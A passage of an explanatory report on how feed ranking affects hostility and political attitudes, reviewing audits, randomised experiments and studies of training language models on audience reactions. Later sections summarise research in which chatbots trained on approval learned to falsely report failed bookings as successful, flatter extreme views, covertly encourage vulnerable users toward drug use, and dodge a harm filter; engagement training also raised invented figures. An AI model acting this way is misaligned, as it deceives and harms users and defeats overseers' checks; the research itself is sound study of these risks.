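In the newest method, a language model decides what each account does. Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 of these agents on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. They wrote 14 character profiles based on census data and a Pew Research Center survey of political types, and gave each profile to 80 accounts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read every post in character and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The agents wrote no posts or replies. They had eight sessions a day, each lasting about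 ten minutes, half on the ranked feed and half on the chronological one. Together they recorded more than 200,000 views of posts.

Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed and about 5.4% of the ranked one, an amplification of 39%, with a margin of error from 14% to 70%. The ranking amplified polarising posts, which set social groups against each other in moral terms, by 32%. It amplified political posts by 14% and right-leaning posts by 23%, while left-leaning posts showed no clear change.

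These averages combine very different results for agents with left-leaning and right-leaning profiles. Left-leaning agents saw 80% more toxic material in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while right-leaning agents saw no clear difference. Part of this gap could arise if the accounts that right-leaning agents followed were already more toxic, leaving less for the ranking to add. The ranked feed also showed more right-leaning posts to both groups, and 17% fewer left-leaning posts to right-leaning agents.

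Because 80 accounts shared each profile, Morosini and colleagues could also change the age, gender or location shown to X while keeping the agent's behaviour the same. On average, this made little difference. The effects varied between profiles, sometimes in opposite directions, but the researchers treat these differences as exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts.

The 32% for polarising posts is close to the 36% for out-group animosity in Milli's data. The definitions differ and the studies are almost two years apart, so the closeness may be chance, but the results from volunteers and agents are in the same direction. The agents' figures are a less certain guide to what people see. Every account was new, and the instructions nudged GPT-4o to react at least once every five posts, so X was tailoring the feed to GPT-4o's imitation of a conservative or a progressive. The ranked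 feed also includes posts from strangers, which the chronological feed leaves out, so the comparison measures the whole effect of switching feeds and not the ranking alone.

### Other platforms and later dates

Results from X do not fully apply to video platforms. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used 68 accounts guided by a language model, with cooking as a neutral comparison. In one part of the study, in September 2025, the accounts searched for and watched 25 videos on a disputed topic, then spent up to an hour a day on TikTok's recommendations for 15 days. The eight accounts interested in US politics received 5,117 political videos, and politics soon made up 60 to 80% of what they saw. Other groups of eight accounts received 735 videos on flat-earth theories, 126 on vaccination and six on climate change, and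 cooking largely took over their feeds. These accounts also watched and liked any cooking video that appeared, which gave TikTok a reason to send more, but so did the accounts that kept getting politics.

*Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) found that recommendations in YouTube's short-video feed moved quickly from the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's election towards entertainment. Both audits mainly tracked topics, so neither shows whether the political videos that remained were more hostile than average. None of the audits described here covers Instagram.

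Findings also go out of date. In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues trained four accounts on both sides of US politics and found that TikTok favoured videos opposing the right, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had found a Republican tilt in 2024. The methods differ, and Pecher's team suggests that events in the United States may have affected which videos were popular. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that such audits reproduce poorly and that their findings hold only for a short time. All three main audits of X use data from 2024 or earlier, before the company introduced its current prediction model and the weights it published in August 2026.

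A new audit of the same design would still miss posts that people write because of the ranking. Suppose hostile posts make up 8% of the chronological feed and 12% of the ranked one, and users then learn that hostile posts reach more people. If the shares rise to 16% and 24%, hostile posts are twice as common in both feeds, yet amplification is still 50%. Milli and colleagues point to a related problem with their baseline. People tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, so over the years the ranking also affects what appears in the chronological feed.

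Synthetic personas could add to both feeds in the same way. Milli, Epstein and Morosini's teams labelled the content of the posts but not whether a person or a machine wrote them, so their results cannot show how much of the hostility came from synthetic personas.

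## How to test whether the feed changes what people think

An audit can show that a ranked feed contains more hostility than a chronological one, but not that the extra hostility changes anyone's mind. Suppose people with angry feeds rate their warmth toward the opposing party at 20 out of 100, and people with calm feeds rate it at 35. An audit would look the same whether the angry posts made their readers colder, people who already disliked the other party followed angrier accounts, or something else, such as a bitter local election, produced both the angry feeds and the cold feelings.

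Random assignment separates these explanations. Researchers randomly assign each volunteer to one of two feeds and survey everyone some weeks later. With thousands of participants, the two groups will be nearly identical in age, politics and temper, and even in traits nobody thought to measure. If the groups' attitudes then differ by more than chance would explain, the feed caused the difference.

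Some participants return to their old feed. Researchers usually still count them in the group they were first assigned to, because people who abandon a feed tend to be those who can't stand it, and dropping them would make the two groups different again.

"Attitudes" covers two things that can change separately. Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing political side, which researchers usually measure by asking people to rate that side from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). A shift in opinion is a change in what people think about an issue, such as immigration. If every voter became more conservative on immigration by the same small amount, average opinion would shift, but left and right would be as far apart as before and might like each other just as much.

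### Replacing the ranked feed on Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiments took place around the 2020 US presidential election, when Meta worked with outside academics to change the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users. Princeton SPIA, the public affairs school where the lead author Andrew Guess worked, describes the results in *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). The experiment on feed ranking covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. Some received a chronological feed for three months, while the others kept the usual ranking.

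On both platforms, the chronological feed showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, it also showed them less uncivil and hateful material, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet the surveys found no significant change in affective polarisation, in how far apart people were on the issues, in political knowledge or in other key attitudes.

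Two related experiments on Facebook also found no effect on polarisation. One removed all reshared posts for three months. Participants saw much less political news and clicked on less partisan news, but their political attitudes stayed the same. They knew less about current events, because more of the reshared news came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. The other experiment showed participants fewer posts from politically like-minded sources.

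Critics later pointed out that Facebook's ranked feed had changed during the study. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary emergency ("break-glass") measures to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, so these measures affected its comparison feed. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used a separate Meta dataset to track views of news articles on Facebook. The share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

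Guess's team had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the whole 24% drop came from the emergency measures and applied equally to the study's ranked feeds, the usual gap would have been closer to 22%. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, the periods do not match exactly, and Meta has not published the timing or effects of most of the measures.

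The criticism mainly concerns what people saw. It weakens the idea that Facebook's ranking normally protects readers from unreliable news, but it doesn't show that people's attitudes would have changed under the usual ranking. If the emergency measures also made the ranked feed less hostile, the experiment compared two fairly calm feeds, so it may have missed an effect of ordinary ranking.

Meta's role in the research also drew attention. The company funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, according to UCD, the Dublin university where one of the critics works. Meta could reject research proposals only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds, and Princeton SPIA reports that the academics had the final say over what they wrote. The academics also registered their plans in advance, but platforms do not register changes to their ranking, and Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company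 could change its feed to look better while researchers are studying it.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Researchers usually need a platform's cooperation to run a realistic experiment on its features, but they rarely get it, according to CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025). For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues avoided the need for it by building a browser extension that intercepted each batch of about 35 posts from X and reordered them before the reader saw them. *Science* published the study in 2025.

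The extension had to recognise hostile political posts within seconds. A small model first picked out the political posts, and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, then checked each of these for eight attitudes. An earlier large study had identified all eight as threats to a healthy democracy:

1. Partisan animosity: dislike of the opposing party's supporters.
2. Support for undemocratic practices: willingness to give up democratic principles for the party's gain.
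3. Support for partisan violence: willingness to use violence against the other side.
4. Support for undemocratic candidates: willingness to ignore democratic practices to get one's own candidates elected.
5. Opposition to bipartisan cooperation: resistance to working with the other party.
6. Social distrust: distrust of people in general.
7. Social distance: resistance to personal contact with the other party's supporters.
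8. Biased evaluation of politicised facts: scepticism about facts that favour the other side's view.

A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of these. Calling a senator an idiot might count as one, while a post would reach four if its writer called the other party's voters liars, swore never to live near them, condemned any deal with them and dismissed their crime figures as fake. About a third of the political posts in participants' feeds still qualified, or 10.6% of all the posts they saw.

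Several of the same researchers had already tried the measure in a laboratory, on a fixed set of posts. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), people who read a feed with such posts moved down scored about 69 for partisan animosity, compared with about 75 for those who read an engagement-based feed.

The field experiment took place in summer 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. Piccardi and colleagues split the participants between two trials. For three days the extension left their feeds alone, and for the next seven it changed the feeds of about half of them. In the trial that reduced hostility, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. A post in third place that expressed five of the attitudes dropped 150 places, although a reader who scrolled far enough could still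 find it. Participants with the altered feed saw 91% fewer hostile posts than the control group.

In the trial that increased hostility, the extension added about eleven hostile posts a day, or 23% more than the control group saw. It took them from the feeds of other participants with the same politics, so they probably included many attacks on the opposing party.

The day after the experiment ended, participants with less hostile feeds rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did on the scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those with more hostile feeds rated it 2.48 degrees colder than their control group did (0.17 to 4.79). The intervals show the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, so the true effects could be close to zero or about twice the reported size. It is reassuring, though, that ratings moved in opposite directions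 in the two trials, as the researchers had predicted.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American affective polarisation. They did not survey participants again, so it is unknown how long the change lasted. Some effects were brief. In short surveys inside the feed, anger rose or fell by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4, but neither effect was detectable in the final survey. Participants were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because 74% had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

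These results are good evidence that hostile posts can make people colder towards the other party, at least briefly. They do not show that X's usual ranking makes people colder than a chronological feed would, because every participant used the ranked feed. They also do not show how much each hostile post matters. The first trial cut the hostile share of the feed by roughly ten percentage points and the second raised it by only about two and a half, yet the effects were similar in size. The added posts may have been more prominent or more one-sided, or the mismatch may be due to chance.

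The team found no measurable effect on how often people visited X, how long they spent there or their rates of liking and reposting. In an exploratory analysis, political posts drew more engagement than non-political ones, but hostile political posts drew no more than other political posts. An engagement-based feed might therefore show people more hostility partly by showing them more politics, though Milli and colleagues' audit suggests this is not the only way.

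### Switching X's ranking on and off

Meta's participants had been using ranked feeds before the experiment, so the study could test only what happens when people stop. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the switch in both directions. In 2023, X let its users choose between a ranked tab and a chronological one. The polling company YouGov recruited active American users, 76% of whom were on the ranked feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds, regardless of which one they had been using, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

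Gauthier's team compared people who switched feeds with people who stayed on the feed they started with. They did this separately for the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed and the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switching the ranking on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to Republican issues (inflation, immigration, crime) | +4.7 | +0.9 |
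| Thinks the criminal investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four changes from switching the ranking on were statistically significant, and none of those from switching it off were. The political effects of switching it on ranged from about 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations after the researchers combined related questions. For example, 19.6% of people who stayed on the chronological feed thought the Trump investigations were unacceptable, compared with 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed. The comparison for switching the ranking off included three times as many people, so a small sample does not explain its lack of significant effects.

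The ranked feed also changed the mix of posts. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% of the feed to 11.3%, while those from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, and liberal ones only from 32.0% to 33.0%. People's views may have moved because they saw more conservative posts, less professional news, or both. The experiment changed all of these at once, so researchers cannot separate their effects.

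Affective polarisation and party identification did not change in either direction. According to *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), from Hodler's university, St. Gallen, opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities. A person can come to see immigration as more urgent within seven weeks without changing party or disliking the other party more.

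The shift in opinion seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. If so, the ranking widened the gap between the parties on the issues without making them like each other less. However, Gauthier and colleagues caution that the sample was too small to test differences between these groups reliably.

The shift to the right may also be specific to X in the United States at that time. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the shift may be a by-product of ranking for engagement (*Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026). He suggested that the same kind of ranking could favour the left in a country where the most engaging political posts come from the left.

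### Why switching off may not undo switching on

One explanation for the difference is that people keep following accounts they found through the ranked feed. Suppose a woman switches to the ranked feed, sees several posts by a conservative activist she had never heard of, and follows him. When she goes back to the chronological feed, she still sees his posts.

Gauthier and colleagues found signs that people who switched the ranking on became more likely to follow conservative activists, with no clear change in their likelihood of following liberal accounts or news outlets. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts on these people's chronological tab, whether or not they viewed it, was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched, a relative increase of 60%. There was no such difference before the experiment. These figures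 are less certain than the survey results because they come from the minority of participants who ran a browser extension for the researchers.

Hysteresis occurs when a change persists after its cause is gone. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with long-time users of the language app Duolingo who are asked to stop for a week. They would remember nearly everything, but it would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them nothing.

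On this view, the three experiments may not conflict. Guess's team removed the ranking for people who had used it for years and found no change in their attitudes. Gauthier's team also found no change when they removed the ranking on X, and found an effect only when they introduced it to people who had not been using it. Piccardi's extension instead pushed hostile posts down the feed, even those from accounts the participant followed.

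Other experiments fit this explanation. Leaving a platform also removes the posts of followed accounts, and Gauthier and colleagues note that people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. A similar experiment before the 2020 election found a drop in support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold set in advance. In *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity*, researchers paid X users to unfollow strongly partisan influencers. The users' feelings towards the other party improved by 23.5% compared with a control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. This is more direct evidence that followed accounts matter, although it concerns feelings towards the other party, which did not change in Gauthier's experiment.

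### What the explanation leaves open

The researchers assigned each person's new feed at random, but people had chosen their original feed themselves. Those who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a college degree and more likely to use X for hard news. Gauthier's team adjusted for these differences and got similar results, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. For example, people with a strong wish to control what they read might both avoid the ranked feed and react more strongly to it.

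The accounts people follow also don't explain why hostility affected feelings in one study and not in another. Facebook's chronological feed contained less uncivil material than its ranked feed, yet people who used it did not become warmer towards the other party. The reduction may have been much smaller than the 91% in Piccardi's experiment, or the increase in political posts may have cancelled out its effect. On X, switching to the ranked feed for seven weeks left affective polarisation unchanged, even though audits had found extra hostility in that feed. The switch also brought more entertainment and less news, so it tested the effect of hostility much less precisely than Piccardi's experiment did.

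The explanation also doesn't show that Facebook's ranking had changed people's opinions before 2020. Removing the ranking might make no difference if it had already changed opinions and the effect persisted, but would also make no difference if the ranking had never had an effect. To find out which is true, researchers would have to introduce Facebook's ranked feed to people who had not been using it, as Gauthier's team did on X, and such people are now hard to find.

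### What short trials on individuals miss

The experiments lasted between ten days and three months, while many people have used ranked feeds for years. The effect on opinion could grow with longer exposure, or fade as people get used to the feed. Both X studies recruited paid volunteers who used X regularly, and Gauthier and colleagues expect smaller effects on occasional users. All three experiments took place in the United States. The two that found effects were both on X, which has since changed its ranking. None of the three tested whether posts from synthetic personas affect readers differently.

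Random assignment also works best when one participant's treatment does not affect another participant, but on social media it often does. A woman with a chronological feed sees posts that her friends found through their ranked feeds and shared, so ranking still has some influence on what she sees. This makes the two groups more alike and can hide an effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that most such complications push results towards zero, though some could exaggerate them.

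An earlier Facebook experiment shows how much influence can pass between friends. Users saw a message that let them announce that they had voted and see how many others had done so. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it, and about 280,000 more through their friends. Counting only the people who saw the message would have missed most of its effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole groups of connected people to the same feed, as platforms already do when testing their own products, but the Meta election studies assigned people individually.

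No experiment has moved an entire country to a different feed. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* simulates such a change, using a model based on retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. When all the simulated users switched to a chronological feed, the audiences of these accounts became less divided into separate camps in every run. When only a tenth of users switched, this happened in 86% of runs. Trials that survey individuals would not detect this effect, because it is a change in how audiences overlap rather than in what any one person thinks.

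However, the model doesn't predict opinions, and its users can retweet only accounts they had already retweeted the month before. It therefore leaves out how people discover and follow new accounts. Those new follows may be why switching off the ranking on X had so little effect.

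## What happens when a language model is trained on audience reactions

A language model writes a post one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible next word a probability and usually picks one of the more likely ones. Training on audience reactions changes the model's weights so that wording from successful posts becomes more probable. Brady's team found a loose parallel in people, who expressed slightly more outrage after getting likes for it. What a model learns to write depends heavily on which reactions the developer rewards.

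### From reactions to a training signal

The number of likes a post gets depends on who posted it as well as on what it says. In *Predicting Social Media Engagement using Machine Learning* (2026), a study of posts by brands, the brand's identity alone explained about 69% of the variation in engagement, and adding the content of the posts raised this to 82%. A model trained on the most-liked posts might therefore learn to sound like a famous brand, which would do little for an unknown account. Comparing two posts on the same subject, shown to the same readers, avoids this problem.

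El and Zou used the simplest version, called rejection fine-tuning. Suppose a model reads an article about the cycle lane and writes two posts. Twelve of twenty readers prefer the one that predicts chaos for drivers, and eight prefer the one that lists the dates of the roadworks. The developer discards the second post and adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −average of log P(preferred post | article)

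Here P(preferred post | article) is the probability that the model generates exactly that post when given that article. It is the product of the probabilities of all the words in the post. If the model gives "chaos" a probability of 1% at its place in the sentence, that word adds 4.6 to the loss. At 10%, it adds 2.3.

The formula does not account for why readers chose the post or how much it won by, so a vote of 20 to 0 counts the same as 11 to 9. Training also reinforces every word of the winning post. If the post contained an invented figure that no reader noticed, the model becomes more likely to produce that figure.

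In a variant that El and Zou call text feedback, the model also learns to predict what each reader said about the two posts:

loss = loss above − λ × average of the sum of log P(reader's comment | article, both posts)

The sum runs over all twenty readers, and λ sets how much their comments count (El and Zou set it to 1). If several readers wrote that the dates were useful but dull, their comments give the model information that the vote alone would not.

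Reward-based training adds a second model. Developers first train this reward model on past reactions, so that it can give any text a score, r. With pairs of posts, they usually fit the scores to this rule:

P(readers prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model scores one post a point higher than another, the higher-scoring post should win about 73% of the time. The language model then writes new posts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This method can use posts that no reader has seen, but the reward model makes mistakes, and training can favour text that scores well because of them, which researchers call reward hacking.

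### What El and Zou found

El and Zou trained two open models with about 8 billion weights each, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used 1,024 news articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to write a post that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". To simulate the twenty readers, they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, short character biographies, including those of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

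The larger GPT-4o then checked the test posts for "disinformation", which El and Zou defined as any number or quantitative claim that was not in the article. It also checked for encouragement of unsafe or illegal acts.

| Model | Win rate against untrained version | Posts with disinformation | Posts with unsafe encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | | 1.66% | 1.60% |
| Qwen, preferred posts | 55.4% | 3.97% | 1.69% |
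| Qwen, preferred posts and comments | 57.5% | 4.79% | 1.86% |
| Llama, untrained | | 7.78% | 0.98% |
| Llama, preferred posts | 52.8% | 6.64% | 1.24% |
| Llama, preferred posts and comments | 52.4% | 5.53% | 1.37% |

The paper's summary describes the best result as a "7.5% engagement boost", meaning that simulated readers chose the trained Qwen's post over the untrained one's 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% in an even contest. The summary also reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 posts to 49. In Llama, disinformation fell while the win rate rose, so a model could win more readers without producing more disinformation.

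The definition of disinformation is too broad and too narrow. A post promising "three things to know" might count, while a false accusation without a number would not. In the paper's example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model wrote 80. People who checked 20 of GPT-4o's labels for disinformation agreed with 18.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Disinformation rose in one of the four trained models, the Qwen trained on comments, from 2.70% to 4.79%. Average unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The untrained Qwen's disinformation rate was 1.66% in the first experiment and 2.70% in this one. That difference must come from chance or from the particular posts tested, so small changes in the table mean little, though the rise to 4.79% is probably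 too large to be chance alone.

None of these checks measured hostility. The closest evidence comes from a separate task in which the same models wrote campaign speeches for simulated voters. GPT-4o checked the speeches for charged populist language, such as "take back" or "the system is broken", which became more common in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience. With the character biographies, it rose from 26.7% of speeches to about 30% in Qwen, and from 23.0% to between 24% and 25% in Llama. This is the paper's most consistent sign that audience preference can push a model towards divisive language, although a speaker can use a phrase such as "fight for the people" without attacking anyone.

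El and Zou also tested a third task, writing sales pitches, and it was the only one they checked with real people. They showed participants 49 pairs of product descriptions and asked which description in each pair would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% win rate with simulated customers. El and Zou treat the 925 choices as independent, but they came from only 38 people and 49 pairs, so the result is less certain than they calculated. Participants did not judge whether the descriptions were true. The test supports the idea that training on a simulated audience can help a model please real customers, but it does not show that real readers reward invented figures.

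The experiment shows that a simple form of training, which took one to two hours per run on a single processor, can make posts somewhat more appealing to a simulated audience. The training can also have side effects that the instructions forbid. El and Zou call this trade of honesty for success "Moloch's Bargain", after an essay by Scott Alexander, who also wrote "Sort by Controversial". The term fits their Qwen results for social media better than their Llama ones.

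### Whether simulated readers behave like real ones

Simulated readers may reward things that real readers would not. El and Zou's readers saw the two posts but not the article, so the model wasn't penalised for inventing a death toll. On a real platform, someone might post the correct figure in the replies. El and Zou accept that real users could penalise fabrication in this way and reduce the effect. But many real readers haven't read the article either.

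A language model may also favour text in its own style, so a model trained on GPT-4o-mini's choices may learn that style rather than what people enjoy. The readers had to like one of two posts. They could not scroll past both or write an angry reply, so the experiment provides little evidence about an operator who wants to provoke arguments.

A polite simulated audience might also err in the other direction, by rewarding hostility less than a real one does. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), a study of how to build simulated social networks, notes that developers make language models helpful and pleasant, unlike much of the conversation on social media. Training the models on real social media data improved their average match with human opinions on a standard test, but made little difference to a model that already matched them well.

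Other researchers build their simulations from the past posts of real users. *BluePrint* (2025) is a dataset for training models to predict what a type of user will post, like, follow or repost. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) gives a model between 3 and 29 of a person's earlier replies and asks it to write the next one. Both projects train models to imitate people, whatever reactions those people get. These models might be better test readers than Dorothy, but they do not show what happens when a model learns to maximise reactions.

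### Real likes with an estimated score

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025) used real people's likes to select training data in *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*. They collected 2.76 million comments on Brazilian videos about climate change, then trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on emotional comments from the most-liked 10% and another on emotional comments chosen at random. The first copy's comments had a predicted engagement score of 7.25 likes, compared with 2.20 for the second.

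Dong and colleagues predicted each generated comment's score without showing either set of comments to YouTube users. They converted the comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, found the most similar real comment outside the training data, and used that comment's likes as the score. If a model wrote "our children will pay for this" and the closest real comment had nine likes, the generated comment scored nine. The real comment might have received those likes because it appeared early or under a popular video.

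The scores also depend on how many real comments are used to calculate them. With the two closest comments instead of one, the model trained on popular comments scored 4.88 and the other model scored 2.07. With four, the scores were 7.96 and 2.48. The first model always scored higher, but the size of its lead is unreliable. Its comments were also less similar to their closest real matches than the other model's were, so its score is a rougher estimate.

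The same study shows that a model trained on likes can easily learn a superficial cue such as length. One model, trained to pick the more popular of two comments, was right 88% of the time for random pairs. When the two comments were of similar length, its accuracy fell to 49%, no better than chance. Accuracy rose back to 76% when the model also received information about the video, so it could use more than length.

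Dong and colleagues also trained models to write comments accepting or denying climate change. The acceptance model scored 3.23 and the denial model 1.91. A model trained on more extreme denial scored 2.37, higher than the first denial model, but this audience still seems to have preferred comments that accepted climate change.

### Training on live reactions

Meta has published the most direct tests with real audiences. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained the Meta AI chatbot on users' heart reactions to its messages. Users gave hearts to about one message in a thousand. The team trained a reward model on a million past messages to predict hearts, then combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety.

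Researchers tested three versions of a chatbot, each on at least a million user prompts. Giving heart reactions a small weight in training raised their rate by 9.7%. A weight three times as large raised it by 28%, from 0.10% of messages to about 0.128%, but the chatbot's helpfulness score fell by 16%. The chatbot became more cheerful and began to say goodbye for no reason. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so past messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely to receive a heart. The share of messages containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said it at every turn.

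A language model can be trained to write public posts with clicks as the reward. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to pick which version of an old Facebook advert drew more clicks. The versions differed only in their text, so the advertiser's name and the picture did not affect the comparison. The researchers then used the reward model to train a model that suggests wording to advertisers. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 US advertisers, those with the new model got 6.7% more clicks per view than those with a model that imitated good adverts (about 3.3% compared with 3.1%). The advertisers chose which suggestions to run and could edit them first. The researchers measured clicks and use of the tool, but not whether the adverts became less truthful.

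In that trial, Meta trained the model once, on old results, and did not retrain it on reactions to its own adverts. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Meta did retrain repeatedly, which runs the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta released eight more versions, using conversations with each one to help train the next. It compared each new version with its predecessor in a week-long trial. Seven of the eight increased engagement, raising how widely people used the characters by up to 8.8% and how much those users engaged by up to 19.4%.

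Even this loop depended partly on paid annotators, who provided the main reward by choosing the more engaging of two replies. User behaviour, such as continuing the conversation within ten minutes or giving a thumbs-up, only helped to select training examples. Nie and colleagues found it too noisy to serve as the main reward, and write that how to use it well remains an open question.

In one comparison, a model trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations produced 10.6% more engagement per active user than one trained on prompts from earlier versions. The training loop went wrong once, when the twelfth version, which used far more emojis, scored much better with the reward model but engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Over the whole project, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. The team tracked refusals, formatting, tone and quality across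 versions, but not truthfulness or manipulation.

Live experiments have trained models on users' reactions and then tested the retrained models on users, in private chats with openly artificial characters. No published experiment appears to have done this with public posts by synthetic personas, or to have used shares, angry replies or arguments as the reward. The models in Meta's chat experiments became more cheerful, which suggests that training on reactions does not by itself make a model hostile. Rewarding furious replies might produce a very different model, but the evidence for that is indirect.

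### Chatbots that learned to manipulate

Training a model on approval can reward manipulation as well as cheerfulness. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained chatbots on approval from simulated users in four kinds of conversation. One chatbot had a booking tool that always failed, but users couldn't see the failure. They disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In conversations about politics, a chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

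In another set of conversations, users described personal problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Williams and colleagues set up only 2% of these users to approve of harmful encouragement, and gave them traits such as gullibility. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while still giving nearly everyone else sound advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change. If a synthetic persona behaved this way, checking its typical posts could miss the harm.

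The team chose situations where they expected trouble and programmed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The results therefore show what a model can learn from such rewards, but not how often real users give them. Han's chatbot, trained on heart reactions from real users, learned to say goodbye too often, which is a much milder form of the same problem.

### Larger models and penalties for falsehood

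El and Zou's models were small for their time, and current ones are far more capable. A stronger model might copy figures from an article more reliably, or it might be better at learning what an audience rewards. El and Zou also trained GPT-4o-mini, but its posts won only 51.7% of contests after training on preferred posts, and 49.0% after training on comments as well. They report no disinformation figures for it. OpenAI's system rejected their attempt to train it on election speeches but accepted the social media task.

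The effect also appears in models with more than 8 billion weights. Williams and colleagues found harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights, and the chatbot that said goodbye too often had 70 billion. None of these models is close to the strongest now available, so how the effect changes with capability remains unknown.

Olejnik (2025) argues in *AI Propaganda factories with language models* that small models are still relevant to influence operations, because an operator can train and run them privately, without a company watching for misuse. He cites Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama, with extra training and a reward model to select its replies, matched or beat the much larger GPT-4o at persuasion in several settings. The gain in persuasiveness came with a loss of accuracy.

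A developer could try to prevent such losses by penalising false statements during training. El and Zou told their models to stay faithful to the facts but did not penalise posts that strayed from them. A penalty for figures that do not appear in the article would probably remove much of what they counted as disinformation. It might not reduce engagement much, since Llama's win rate rose while it invented fewer figures. But it would not affect populist slogans, which contain no figures.

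Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the models' scores on safety tests. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about success, but the chatbot then learned to avoid complaints by talking people out of booking, which the filter did not catch. For example, it raised doubts about the weather at their destination.

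An operator who wants heated posts has little reason to add such safeguards, and may not need to train a model. Olejnik instructed four models, without training them further, to play eight political characters and respond to 180 Reddit discussions. Extreme content was more common when the models had to answer someone else's argument than when they replied only to the original post. The assigned character affected the replies more than the choice of model did. One of the four models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, judged all the replies, so the results do not show how real readers would have reacted.

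## How to tell whether an account is synthetic

Outsiders can rarely see whether a person or a machine runs an account. They infer it from the account's posts, its profile, the timing of its activity and its links with other accounts, and sometimes from records that a platform or an AI company discloses.

### Automated, AI-assisted and coordinated accounts

Synthetic personas are often automated and coordinated, but neither trait proves that an account is synthetic. An automated account posts through software, and some, such as a weather service that publishes a warning every hour, don't pretend to be a person. A coordinated network is a group of accounts that act together, and people may write every word, as they did at the Internet Research Agency. Machine-worded text isn't proof either, because someone may draft a post about a new job, ask a chatbot to polish it, and publish it under their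 real identity.

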